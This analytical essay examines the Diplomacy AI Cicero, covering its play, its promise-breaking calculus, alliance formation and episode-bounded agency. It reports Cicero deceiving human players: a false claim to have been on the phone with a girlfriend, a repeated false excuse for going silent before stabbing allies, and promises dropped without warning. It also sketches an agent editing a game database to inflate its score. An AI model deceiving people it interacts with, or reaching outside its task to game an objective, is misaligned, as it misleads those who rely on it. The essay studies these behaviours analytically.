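In *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called Cicero's planner "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy", based on a recorded game between one person and six Ciceros. He thought Cicero's advantages came mostly from the format. In online Diplomacy, people write at length to those they want as allies and go quiet with those they are about to attack. Cicero could send detailed messages to all six opponents for the whole game, including the one it was about to attack. In the recorded game, the person playing Russia broke an agreement with Austria because the Cicero playing Austria didn't answer him for a turn, which he took as a sign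 that it was about to attack him. Mowshowitz expected Cicero to do badly at a world championship with full-length turns.

A member of the Cicero team who had come third in that year's North American championship disagreed. He said that expert players generally considered Cicero's tactics and strategy extremely strong, and saw more room for improvement in its dialogue. Another expert he consulted defended a French move that Mowshowitz had criticised. He also pointed out that Diplodocus had won its tournament without a fixed end date, and argued that stopping at 1908 had hurt Cicero because it handled endgames well. Mowshowitz added a note to his article about these objections.

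The evidence favours the Cicero team on tactics. One recorded game is a small sample, and Cicero's results in the 2024 study, where turns were twice as long, are hard to explain if its planner was mediocre. Mowshowitz has more support on the importance of sending many messages, since Cicero sent about 205 per game in that study and people sent about 107.

His other main criticism was that Cicero could lose an advantage once people knew they were playing against it. Stabbing a human player is risky because the reaction is hard to predict, and a few players will spend the rest of the game on revenge. Cicero benefited from that caution when people took it for a person, but it mostly didn't retaliate. In the recorded game, the Russian player recovered from a bad start partly by realizing this and attacking whenever he saw an opening. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy*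 made a similar point about honesty, which works well until opponents know that a player will never betray them.

The players in the 2024 study did know they were playing with an AI, and they lied to Cicero more than to people. They labelled each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and marked 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other people. They sent Cicero more messages, but they also lied to it at a higher rate, in 5.3% of messages compared with 2.0% of those to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied to Cicero more freely because they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge.

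## Whether Cicero was honest

Cicero's developers and critics disagree about whether it lied to the people it played with. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of AI systems that mislead people, Park, Goldstein and colleagues called it "an expert liar". The critics dispute whether the developers succeeded in building an honest negotiator, and the answer depends on what counts as dishonest. They aren't accusing Cicero of cheating, because the rules of Diplomacy allow lying, and people lied to Cicero.

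### Five ways to mislead an ally

Suppose Cicero is playing Italy. France attacks Munich expecting support from Italy's army in Tyrolia, but the army moves to Piedmont, on the French border. Italy could have misled France in several ways.

| What Italy did | What Cicero's design did about it |
|---|---|
| Lied: promised support while planning to move to Piedmont | Gave the language model the planned move as an input |
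| Dropped a promise: planned the support when promising it, then changed plans | Charged a little for moves that don't fit the conversation |
| Kept quiet: planned to move to Piedmont and didn't mention it | Nothing, and one filter encouraged it |
| Made an error: planned to move to Piedmont, but the language model wrote "support" | Compared each draft with the plan |
| Invented a fact: blamed a phone call for not replying | Blocked about 100 words and phrases |

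A person whose message contradicts their plan may be lying or mistaken, depending on whether they meant to mislead. Cicero has no component for promising one order while planning another, because the planner passes its actual choice for the current turn to the language model. If a message contradicts that choice, the language model has departed from its input. A filter catches only some of these contradictions.

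The value filter makes this difference less clear. It drops the three of eight drafts that are worst for Cicero's expected score. When this filter applies, each remaining draft's chance of selection rises from one in eight to one in five. No part of Cicero is designed to deceive, but if the other filter misses a false message, Cicero is more likely to send it when it helps Cicero's position, for example by reassuring France rather than alarming it.

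The safeguard against lying also covers only Cicero's own orders for the current turn. An intent contains nothing about loyalty, what a third player has said, or why Cicero didn't reply. The language model imitated human messages on these subjects, and people in its training games sometimes lied. The designers removed likely lies only from the data for the model that labelled intents.

Cicero dropped promises because it recalculated its plan after every message. A message could match the plan when Cicero sent it and be out of date seconds later, and nothing made Cicero send a correction. In the fast league games, Cicero had no single plan, because each conversation had its own machine. The machine writing to France could be planning to support France while the one writing to Germany planned to attack France, and each message would match the plan on its own machine.

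### The price of a broken promise

Cicero doesn't treat a promise as a limit on what it may do. A promise affects its orders only through the anchor policy. Suppose that after Italy's promise, the anchor policy gives supporting France a probability of 0.95 and the stab 0.01. Under Cicero's rule for choosing its own action, it stabs France if

*u*(stab) + 0.003 · ln 0.01 > *u*(support) + 0.003 · ln 0.95,

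where *u* is the expected share of the final score. Rearranging gives

*u*(stab) − *u*(support) > 0.003 · ln 95 ≈ 0.014.

Cicero therefore breaks its word when doing so gains it more than about 1.4 percentage points, a tenth of the average player's score. In the first section's scoring example, a leader with ten centres gained 7.3 points by taking one more from the player in second place, which is about five times that threshold.

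The penalty for a stab rises slowly as the stab becomes less likely under the anchor policy. It is 0.021 at a probability of one in a thousand and 0.027 at one in ten thousand, although a move that unlikely might not make the list of 35 candidates.

Part of this penalty would exist without the promise. Suppose that before Italy promised anything, the anchor policy gave support a probability of 0.60 and the stab 0.10. The penalty for the stab would already have been 0.003 · ln 6, or 0.0054. The promise raises it to 0.0137, so the promise itself adds only 0.0083 to Cicero's penalty.

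People may accept a much greater disadvantage to keep a promise because they expect the other player to remember. Cicero's developers gave a similar reason for making it honest. According to the Vice article *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, honesty is more common and more useful in high-level play, where alliances make more complex long-term strategies possible. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues that each lie makes the other player less likely to trust you in future.

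Cicero's planner doesn't account for the downside of breaking a promise, because its value function doesn't register whether an attack breaks one. The designers imposed honesty on Cicero's messages because they believed it would be advantageous, but they didn't impose it on its orders, where a promise counts for about a percentage point.

### The charge by Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. Their definition is based on behaviour so that it doesn't depend on whether an AI system has beliefs or desires. They count a commitment as honest only if it was honest when made and later actions uphold it. Park told Courthouse News that he found it suspicious that an agent could finish in the top 10% and still be largely honest, so his team searched the game records that Meta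 had released.

Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had already defended it on Twitter. He said that it would never intentionally backstab an ally and that its messages matched what it planned to do at the time, but that it sometimes changed its mind. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this defence with the survey's examples and criticises both sides.

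In one game, Cicero played France and discussed an invasion of the North Sea with Germany. It then promised to defend England there, but afterwards told Germany to go ahead, adding that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal with Germany before it made the promise. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

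The LessWrong essay describes how Lewis's explanation could still be true. Cicero's first message asked Germany which of them should advance, so it may not have decided anything yet. It may have planned to support England when it said so, then changed its plan again before writing back to Germany. Its remark about England would then describe a belief left over from a sincere message. The essay's author considers this reading possible but absurd, and thinks it matters more whether Cicero's messages and moves together misled another player and left that player worse off.

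The reading is less absurd for Cicero than for a person, because Cicero's plan could change with every message. Its planner also couldn't have devised the plot that Park and colleagues describe, in which Cicero builds a fake alliance so that England leaves itself open. The planner chooses orders for one turn at a time and can't represent a plan like that, so calling the deception "premeditated" goes beyond the evidence. But Cicero's message did mislead England, and Cicero then mentioned England's false belief to Germany instead of correcting it.

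In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a demilitarised zone, an area both would leave empty, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England together. In another game, it played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the person playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to make some easy gains in Turkey and then attack Austria.

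Both cases fail the requirement that later actions uphold a commitment. The LessWrong essay calls this requirement too strict. Its author imagines someone who agrees to share a flat, then gets a dream job in another town and backs out. They have broken an agreement but haven't deceived anyone, especially if they tell the other person straight away. The comparison only partly defends Cicero because, as the author points out, Cicero gave its allies no warning.

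Cicero's explanation to Russia doesn't show whether it had planned to keep the agreement. The planner predicts betrayals, and if it expected Russia to attack, betraying Russia could have been worthwhile. But the language model never receives the planner's reasons, so its explanation could only have been correct by coincidence.

Cicero once went offline for ten minutes because of a technical failure. When another player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that the lie may have helped Cicero by making it seem more human. They took the example from Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, so the team had not hidden it.

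A change of plan can't excuse this message, because it would have been false under any plan. But the message is weak evidence that Cicero was lying strategically, since such excuses are common in online games and the language model had learned from those games. The designers had blocked certain words to prevent such inventions. The block caught ten drafts in a sample of 1,330 from the league games, but it missed the message about the phone call.

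### What the records can settle

The released messages and orders can show that Cicero broke an agreement, but not that its promise was false when it made it. That depends on what Cicero planned at the time. Someone could run the released models on the same position and conversation to see which plans were likely, but because Cicero samples possible moves at random, this wouldn't recover the plan it actually had.

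A few examples can't establish how often Cicero misled people. Park and colleagues write that it "systematically" betrayed its allies, but they don't give a rate. In later games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, an automated check found fewer broken commitments per message from Cicero than from people, though the check made many errors. "Largely honest" is a fair description of what Cicero told people about its current plans, but it is too generous if it includes promises that Cicero dropped without warning. Cicero was not "totally honest", which is how Vice described the designers' aim.

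Park and colleagues also present Cicero as evidence that an AI system can learn to deceive because deception helps it win. Cicero's training doesn't fit this claim well. The self-play that taught it to value positions included no messages, and its language model learned by imitating people, so no stage of training rewarded lies for helping to win a game. Cicero misled people mainly because it gave human-sounding reassurances while its planner could still choose moves that went against them.

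Nothing in Cicero's training adjusted its mixture of honesty and deception, which undermines the LessWrong essay's claim that this mixture must be close to the best one for winning.

When the survey drew press coverage in 2024, Meta told the *New York Post* that its researchers' models were "trained solely to play the game Diplomacy", according to a report reposted by the blog Prophecy Update (2024). This is a reason to doubt that Cicero would deceive people outside the game, where it couldn't operate. But the statement doesn't address the examples or support the claim that Cicero was largely honest within the game.

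### Silence, and the excuse that followed

Cicero's designers never meant it to reveal everything. Bakhtin and colleagues compare Diplomacy to Rock-Paper-Scissors, in which you shouldn't announce that you are about to play rock. They describe good communication as using "discretion" about what to reveal, and they used the value filter to achieve this.

According to Zijlstra, whose account Dharna and colleagues include, Cicero stopped writing to a player when it had decided to stab them or do something else they would dislike, because its honest drafts failed the filter. It also sometimes stopped writing when an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero. The published design doesn't fully explain this silence, because the value filter always leaves five of the eight drafts. The other filters, or the model that decided when to write, must also have contributed.

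At the start of the next turn, Cicero would quite often apologise, saying that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. This was untrue, since Cicero received messages as they arrived and recalculated its plan each time. Zijlstra thinks it had picked up the excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. He says the excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person. The ally often forgave the "mistake", and Cicero kept what it had gained.

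This excuse supports the charge of deception better than the phone call does. Cicero used it repeatedly, it gave people a false belief about why Cicero had acted against them, and it helped Cicero keep their cooperation. Zijlstra was speaking from memory and gave no count, but as a member of the team he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The excuse also shows a weakness in using silence to avoid lying, because Cicero had to explain its silence afterwards and the language model produced a false explanation that no filter could check.

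*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a system that learned to hide information without an explicit model of its opponents. The paper is wrong about the hiding, because Cicero's designers built a filter that predicts how the recipient will react to each draft message. The false excuse is a better example of behavior that nobody designed.

### Making promises worth keeping

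Cicero's designers tried to make its messages match its plans. A team at DeepMind tried instead to encourage honesty by having agents punish those that break agreements. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), Diplomacy agents can't talk freely but can agree on contracts for the next turn. In one kind of contract, two players promise not to attack each other's units or centres. In another, they fix every order that both will give. The agents simulate the next turn to find contracts that benefit both sides.

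When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. These "deviators" looked for the best move assuming their partner would keep the contract, and they won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defences. In one, an agent refuses to make any more contracts with a player who has broken one. In the other, it punishes that player for the rest of the game by choosing moves that maximize

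*Vᵢ* − α · *Vⱼ*,

where *Vᵢ* is its own estimated chance of winning, *Vⱼ* is the contract-breaker's, and α sets how much it cares about punishment. The researchers used α = 1, so the agent would give up a percentage point of its own chances to take more than one from the contract-breaker. Refusing contracts reduced the deviators' advantage, and punishment worked better. When most players punished, deviators won less often than they did.

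A more patient deviator could still benefit. The researchers built an agent that kept its contracts until breaking one offered a large enough immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds so that it won as often as possible against six punishing agents. The tuned agent kept 99.8% of its non-aggression contracts, or 99.7% when contracts fixed every order. In the non-aggression games where it broke a contract, it first did so on turn 82 of 101 on average, and it won 53% of those games. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the punishing agents with non-aggression contracts, and 1.0% more often with contracts that fixed every order.

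This agent has no built-in preference for honesty, but it keeps more than 99% of its promises because breaking them early does it a lot of harm. It has less reason to keep a promise as its partners lose the power to retaliate. In Cicero, the penalty for breaking a promise depends on what people usually do after such a conversation, not directly on the betrayed ally's ability to retaliate.

Agents lose something by punishing others, so those that keep learning may stop, and the researchers found that a population of punishing agents wasn't completely stable. They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents might help. Their agents could tell exactly when someone had broken a contract, because each contract listed the permitted moves. Deciding when to punish a player for breaking a vague promise of friendship would be much harder. All the players were programs, so the study doesn't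 show how people would respond.

### Not telling the players

Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league wrongly believed that all the other players were human, and Cicero did not have to send any message to make them believe it. The webDiplomacy site tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some kinds of games allow AI players. But nobody told the league's players that Cicero was in their games until the study was over.

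Bakhtin and colleagues did not tell players that Cicero was a program because they wanted to see how well it could pass as a person. They also expected that players who knew might favour or attack it, which would make the comparison with people unfair. In games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues, players who knew about Cicero lied to it more than to each other, which supports this concern.

After the experiment, the team told everyone who had played against Cicero that they had done so, offered them a way to contact the researchers, and asked permission to publish their conversations. This gave players control over their data, but it came too late for them to refuse to take part.

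The main objection is that people who join a game of Diplomacy don't agree to let researchers mislead them about who is playing, even though they accept that other players may lie about their plans. Cicero's false statements made this worse. When it claimed to have a girlfriend, for example, it gave the other player a specific reason to think it was human. The stakes were low, since each game took less than two hours and players could lose only points.

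Cicero's developers warn in their paper that similar systems could manipulate people, for example to defraud them, and mention required disclosure of bots in commercial and political settings as one protection. Park and colleagues call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to make clear when people are dealing with an AI system. A secret experiment is compatible with these positions only if research deserves an exception.

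There is a fairly good case for not telling players about Cicero while measuring how well it played, since full disclosure would have changed how people treated it. But the team could have told players that some games would include a program, without saying which. In Meta's no-press tournament, players knew that one of their six opponents was a program, and the researchers still got useful results. A similar warning in the league would have let people decline to play, though some who stayed would probably have spent part of each five-minute turn looking for the program.

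## How trust and alliances formed within one game

Cicero made allies although no part of its planner represented an alliance. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it reasoned about dialogue "purely in terms of players' actions for the current turn". If Cicero played Austria and promised to help Italy, the planner could estimate how the promise would change Italy's orders that turn, but not whether Italy would be more willing to help Austria two years later.

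Meta's presentation of Cicero describes a game in which Cicero used its relationships with other players to keep an ally "in check", but the planner can produce this behaviour from one turn's predictions. For example, if recent orders suggest that Austria's other neighbours are friendly, the planner predicts that they will support Austria or leave it alone. Attacking Austria then has a lower expected reward for Italy, so the planner predicts that Italy is less likely to attack.

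### How an alliance lasted from one turn to the next

Suppose Cicero is playing Austria, and Austria and Italy supported each other's attacks last turn. The anchor policy takes those orders and the two players' recent messages as input. It was trained on human games, so if people who have just helped each other usually keep doing so, it will predict more help from Italy and favour Austrian orders that help Italy. The value function also takes recent orders as input, so it can give Austria a higher expected score when those orders show two neighbours working together.

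Conversation strengthens the pattern. Whenever Cicero's first plan of the turn has Austria and Italy helping each other, Cicero writes to Italy, and if Italy agrees, the next plan depends more heavily on the moves they discussed. Once both players carry out their orders, the following turn begins with a recent record of cooperation. An alliance can last for years of game time this way, even though the planner starts over every turn.

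People also had reason to rely on Cicero, because what it said about its own moves usually matched its plan at the time. An ally who acted on its latest message would often get the promised support.

Cicero also sent many messages, largely because its designers made it start conversations by rule. They had noticed that expert players communicate constantly. In the human games, the top 5% of players by rating sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player, so a model that imitated the average would have missed chances to coordinate. Cicero tended to write longer messages in the first two game years. A person might do the same because early friendliness helps later, but Cicero did not calculate the later benefit of being friendly.

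### What Cicero could remember about an ally

The language models that wrote Cicero's messages and predicted orders could take in at most 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the board, the orders and the conversations. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game. If each took 25 tokens, they would come to about 7,300, so the dialogue model, which took in all six conversations, couldn't have read a whole game's messages at once. The sample input that Bakhtin and colleagues published includes orders from only the last turn in which units moved.

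An ally can put an old promise back into Cicero's input by mentioning it again. But Cicero can't check the reminder against the original message, and the false thank-you to England showed how easily the anchor policy treats an agreement that never happened as real.

Cicero kept no estimate of how trustworthy each player was. It predicted every player's orders with the same six values of λ, whatever that player's record.

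In the earlier example, France had promised not to attack Italy but could gain 0.05 by attacking, and the six values together gave a 54% chance of an attack. If France doesn't attack, that is evidence for a high λ, because a calculating player would almost certainly have attacked. Updating the probabilities of the six values by Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs given new evidence, then lowers the predicted chance of an attack to 14% the next time the same situation arises. If France does attack, the chance rises to 88%.

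Cicero would start from 54% in both cases. Its prediction could still change, because the anchor policy responds to a recent attack or an angry message. But once those have dropped out of the input, Cicero can't distinguish a loyal ally from a former traitor if they are in the same position and write similar messages.

### Relying, being relied on, and investing

Austria relies on Italy when it chooses orders that would turn out badly if Italy broke its word, such as leaving Trieste unguarded next to Italian Venice, and Italy can rely on Austria in the same way. A player invests in the relationship by giving something up now to make the relationship more valuable later. For example, Austria might let Italy take a centre that Austria could have taken, hoping that Italy will become a more dependable neighbour.

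Bakhtin and colleagues publish a conversation that helps tell these apart. In a test game, Cicero played Austria and one of the researchers played Italy. Italy asked about long-term plans and whether it should attack Turkey or go west. Cicero pointed out that Turkey had committed against Russia and recommended a Lepanto, a well-known plan in which Italy ships an army east to attack Turkey. Italy liked the idea but said it would need Austria's help in 1902. "Of course, happy to do that!" Cicero replied. The researchers present this as Cicero building an alliance by discussing longer-term strategy.

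Cicero was well equipped to rely on Italy because a friendly conversation lowers the predicted chance of an Italian attack, and the planner can weigh that chance against the benefit of moving the army out of Trieste. If the move gains 0.02 when Italy keeps the peace and loses 0.10 when Italy attacks, it is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack is below one in six.

Cicero also used sensible advice and a warm promise to get Italy to agree to a plan that depended on Austria, but Cicero had worked out little of what it promised. Turkey had only just moved to Armenia, so the conversation probably took place in the fall of 1901. Cicero's intent would then have covered that turn's orders and a guess at those for spring 1902, but not the fall of 1902, when a Lepanto usually reaches the Turkish coast.

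Austria gave up nothing when Cicero made the promise, so the promise wasn't an investment. Austria would make a sacrifice only in 1902, if it had to use its armies for Italy's benefit. The planner might choose to help then because the value function rated the resulting position highly. It would even give up 0.01 of the total score to help, if the anchor policy made helping at least 28 times as likely as the better move. But that allowance rewards Austria for acting as a person would after such a conversation, whether or not Italy ever returns the favour. Cicero couldn't estimate the value of a loyal Italy in 1905 and use that to decide how much to sacrifice for its loyalty.

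The published exchange ends with the agreement, so it shows Cicero winning an ally's confidence but not whether it deserved it.

In a second test game, Cicero won cooperation with a more immediate offer. It played France and wanted Tunis, which Turkey, again one of the researchers, refused to give up. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey called them impossible targets, so Cicero listed the fleet moves that would let Turkey take Rome that fall, and Turkey agreed. To accept, Turkey only had to believe that the moves would work and that France wouldn't interfere for the rest of the year, not that their friendship would last.

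Wongkamjan and colleagues call Cicero's communication "more transactional" than the alliance building of top human players. That fits a system that could find good exchanges for the current turn but could not estimate the value of goodwill.

### Cooperation when everyone knows the last turn

Cicero's league games ended after the game year 1908, which raises the question of why any player would stay loyal. Game theorists study this problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each round. The table gives one player's payoffs, using numbers that fit the general conditions in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982).

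| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 1.5 | 0 |

In the last round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does, so both defect. In the second-to-last round, both know they will defect in the last round whatever they do now, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Two rational players therefore earn nothing, although they could have earned a point each in every round by cooperating.

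In experiments, people commonly cooperate for at least some of the game instead, and end up better off. Kreps and colleagues showed that a small doubt about the other player can make cooperation rational. Suppose one player thinks there is a chance δ that the other will play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the first player's previous move. The other player is actually an ordinary, selfish one.

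If the selfish player ever defects against a cooperating partner, the secret is out. Both then know they are in the ordinary game, and backward induction leaves them with nothing from that point on. The defection therefore earns at most 1.5, once. By continuing to act like a tit-for-tat player, the selfish player preserves the doubt, and with it the prospect of many more rounds of cooperation. With a payoff of *a* for defecting against a cooperator and *b* for being the victim, Kreps and colleagues proved that the selfish player will copy tit-for-tat exactly as long as more than

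(2*a* − 4*b* + 2δ) ÷ δ

rounds remain. The total number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit, which doesn't depend on the length of the game.

For the payoffs in the table and δ = 10%, the formula gives 72 rounds. Cicero's games had sixteen rounds of negotiation, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a game that short. But Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose, and a simpler case gives a better idea of what sixteen rounds allow. Suppose your partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. You can defect throughout, or cooperate until the last round and stop early if your partner defects. With *n* rounds left, cooperating is better if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 1/*n*, so cooperation needs very little trust at the start and more as the end approaches. A 7% chance is enough at the start of a sixteen-round game, but it has to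 be above 25% with four rounds left and above 50% with two left.

In another version of the theory, each player thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, not that they might be playing tit-for-tat. Cooperation can then last until the final few rounds, but only if both expect it to. Andreoni and Miller tested the theory on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993). They controlled whether subjects could build a reputation and manipulated their beliefs about how altruistic or irrational an opponent might be. Their subjects' responses strongly supported the theory.

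Doubt about the length of the game can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate when the number of rounds falls just short of being common knowledge. The league players knew the closing date, so any doubt had to be about each other.

### What this means for a game that ends in 1908

Cooperation survives more easily in Diplomacy than in the prisoner's dilemma, partly because some support benefits the helper in the same turn. Backward induction undermines only the favours that depend on a later favour in return. In the first section's example, the players hold 10, 8, 6, 5 and 5 centres. If the player with six helps a player with five take one from the leader on the last turn, the helper gains no centre, but its share of the score rises from 14.4% to 14.9% because the sum of the squared centre counts falls from 250 to 242. Helping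 is therefore the right move, even on the last turn, if the helper's unit has no better use.

Other differences make cooperation harder. A successful betrayal can leave the victim too weak to retaliate, so betrayal is a risk well before the last turn. DeepMind's tuned contract-breaking agent waited until breaking a contract would leave its victim too weak to retaliate.

The league's players thought Cicero was a person, who might hold a grudge. In the terms of Kreps and colleagues, they began each game giving it the same chance of being a tit-for-tat player as any anonymous human. Cicero did little to justify that expectation. Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* quotes Goff as saying that people start to be motivated by revenge and "CICERO never does that". He meant it as praise, but in the theory, the threat of retaliation keeps a selfish partner loyal. The lack of that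 threat may be why people who knew they were facing Cicero lied to it more often than to each other.

The game settings given to Cicero's language models included the length of a turn and the scoring system but not the final year. The anchor policy therefore had no direct sign that the fall of 1908 was the last turn, and could predict ordinary loyalty from allies who knew that it was. The value function did receive the year as input, so it could learn that a late attack leaves little time for retaliation. Together, these would make Cicero somewhat too trusting of its allies at the end and quite ready to betray them. This is a prediction from the design, because Bakhtin and colleagues don't report how often Cicero broke with allies in each game year.

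### When people betray each other

Cicero learned how allies behave from human players, whose alliances in Diplomacy are fragile. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. It counted supporting another player's units as friendly, and invading that player or supporting their enemies as hostile. Friends were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become friends. Friendships that had lasted two seasons (one game year) had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for those that had lasted ten or more.

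This may mean that cooperation builds trust, or that unreliable pairs break up early, leaving mostly reliable ones. Either way, an anchor policy trained on games like these could reasonably predict that an established alliance would continue, provided its input included enough of the alliance's history.

To look for warning signs in the messages, the researchers then compared friendships that ended in betrayal with lasting ones of similar length, at a similar point in the game. Future betrayers were more positive and polite than their victims, and wrote less about future plans. As the betrayal approached, they became even more positive but less polite, while the victims made more requests. A program using only such features could tell whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal 57% of the time, compared with 52% by chance. The cues are real but very weak, so Cicero's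 anchor policy can't have gained much protection from the wording of messages alone.

Niculae and colleagues measured time backwards from the betrayal and matched the friendships by how far the game had gone, so their study can't show whether betrayals cluster before a known last turn, as one would expect from the theory of Kreps and colleagues.

One of their examples closely resembles Cicero's conversation about the Lepanto. Germany proposed a joint campaign to Austria, which had been a good ally for most of the game. Austria called it a perfect plan, added "Happy to follow through," and then invaded Germany. Italy likewise couldn't have told from Cicero's "happy to do that" whether help or an attack would follow.

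Lies are just as hard to spot when players are looking for them. Peskov and colleagues (2020) collected about 17,000 Diplomacy messages in which senders marked their own lies and recipients marked the messages they suspected. Wongkamjan and colleagues used the same method in their games with Cicero. Of the 2,276 messages people sent each other, 45 were lies. Recipients suspected 162 messages, but only five of those were lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which develops a method for detecting deceptive offers, cites both studies to support its point that typical players struggle to recognise an offer that is too good to be true.

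Since players are this bad at judging each other's honesty, their trust in Cicero is weak evidence that it was a reliable ally. They would probably have put about as much trust in anyone who wrote often, sounded friendly and proposed sensible moves.

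## What it means for an agent to be bounded by an episode

An episode is one self-contained run of a task. For a chess program it might be a game, and for a chatbot a conversation with one user. Cicero's episode was a game of Diplomacy that stopped at the end of 1908. Calling Cicero "episode-bounded" could mean at least six things.

| Sense | Question |
|---|---|
| Objective | Does the agent count anything that happens after the episode? |
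| Planning | How far ahead does it work out the consequences of its actions? |
| Memory | Can it look up what happened in earlier episodes? |
| Learning | Does training change its networks between episodes? |
| Recognition | Can others tell that they have met it before? |
| Reach | Can its actions change anything outside the task? |

### An agent with a long memory and a short objective

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Diplomacy agent of the same name, built around a general language model such as GPT-4 without using any human games. Each turn, the model judges who its friends and enemies are, sets a goal such as containing a strong rival, and then negotiates and gives orders. The program stores the position, the goal, the messages and everyone's orders, and later scores how well the goal turned out. In a new game, it looks up turns with a similar position and goal,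 and the model can revise its goal if the earlier goals scored badly.

Richelieu built up this memory by playing all seven powers itself. In games with three Richelieus and four Ciceros, each Richelieu won 5.2% of the time without the memories from self-play and 6.7% with them. Each Cicero won about 6.1%. Guan and colleagues typically ran about 1,000 games per test, so chance could explain Richelieu's slight lead over Cicero, but it is less likely to explain the gain from memory.

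Richelieu uses all this experience for the game in progress. Its instructions make winning that game the long-term goal and give it no goals for later games. It scores each player's honesty, but the designers treat these scores as short-term memory, unlike the stored situations, so it doesn't carry distrust from one game to the next.

Richelieu also shows why memory and learning need separate entries in the table. Its language model stays the same, but the agent improves because it has more to look up. It can add to its memory even during testing. An agent's play may therefore change over time even if its networks are fixed.

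### Other ways the senses come apart

A chess program can search many moves ahead with fixed networks and no record of earlier games. An agent's objective could cover everything that happens over the next century, even if the agent looks only one step ahead and picks whatever seems most promising. During DORA's self-play training, the results of finished games kept changing its networks, although its objective in each game was that game's score.

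Whether an agent is recognized from one game to the next depends on other people's memory. If Cicero had played every league game under the same visible name, it would still have remembered nothing of earlier games, received no training between them and planned only for the current one. But players could have told each other that it seldom took revenge. Cicero would then have had a reputation that its design gave it no reason to protect.

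Reach is independent of the other five. An anonymous program with fixed networks, no memory, one-step planning and an objective that covers only the next minute can still do lasting damage by deleting a company's records. A short objective may even encourage an agent to act outside its task. If a Diplomacy agent could edit webDiplomacy's database, giving itself 18 centres would be the surest way to maximize its score in the current game.

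### Where Cicero stood

| Sense | Cicero in the 2022 league | What set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The final score of the current game | Its planner and value function |
| Planning | One turn of search, then estimates of the final score | Its planner and value function |
| Memory | Part of the current game | The inputs to its models |
| Learning | Probably none between games | Its developers |
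| Recognition | Hidden usernames during games | The league |
| Reach | Orders, and messages to six people | The website and the message filters |

Cicero's objective is unusually easy to establish because its developers wrote it as a formula. The formula includes no outcome after the final score. The planner searches only one turn ahead, but it uses a value function to account for the rest of the game.

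Cicero's networks probably didn't change during its eight weeks in the league. Bakhtin and colleagues don't say so outright, but they call the agent that entered the league "finalized", and their list of its models mentions no training on league games. Experience from earlier games did reach Cicero through its developers, who tuned its nonsense filters on messages from 11 games that the agent had played against people during development. They tested the filters on messages from ten league games played before the finished agent entered.

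**Recognition.** This limit belonged to the league. The same system had less anonymity in the 2024 study, where people knew that Cicero was playing.

Cicero could only submit orders and send messages, but people who read its messages could act on them outside the game. A message could ask for a favour in next week's game or direct someone to a website. Cicero's filters blocked web addresses, email addresses and common names to further protect the privacy of people in its training data. They also blocked the phrase "previous game" to stop invented claims. Both filters may have helped confine Cicero to its task, though the designers didn't add them for that purpose.

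The planner's design was a stronger limit. The planner could steer messages only by choosing moves on the board, so it could not pursue an aim such as getting a player's email address. The language model could still have written such a request by imitation.

### Habits from longer relationships

Cicero's language model generated messages about other games because it learned from people who wrote about them. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, past and future games were common topics in the human messages, along with players' personal lives. At least some of these players must have had relationships that lasted longer than one game.

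The anchor policy complicates the claim that Cicero was bounded by a single game. Suppose a human player keeps a promise on the last turn, against their own interest in that game, because they expect to meet the same ally next month. The anchor policy reproduces the habit but not the reason for it. Cicero may then keep a similar promise even though it has nothing to gain after the game ends.

The models that wrote Cicero's messages and supplied its anchor policy had an input for whether a game was anonymous, which may have weakened the effect. If people keep fewer promises when nobody can recognise them, the models could learn that difference, but they couldn't remove habits that people bring to every game.

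Habits copied from human players had little direct influence on Cicero's own orders, because the planner gave human-like play little weight when choosing them. They had more influence on its predictions of other players, where they were mostly useful information because its opponents did have such habits. Cicero copied people most heavily in its messages, where its friendliness came from imitating them.

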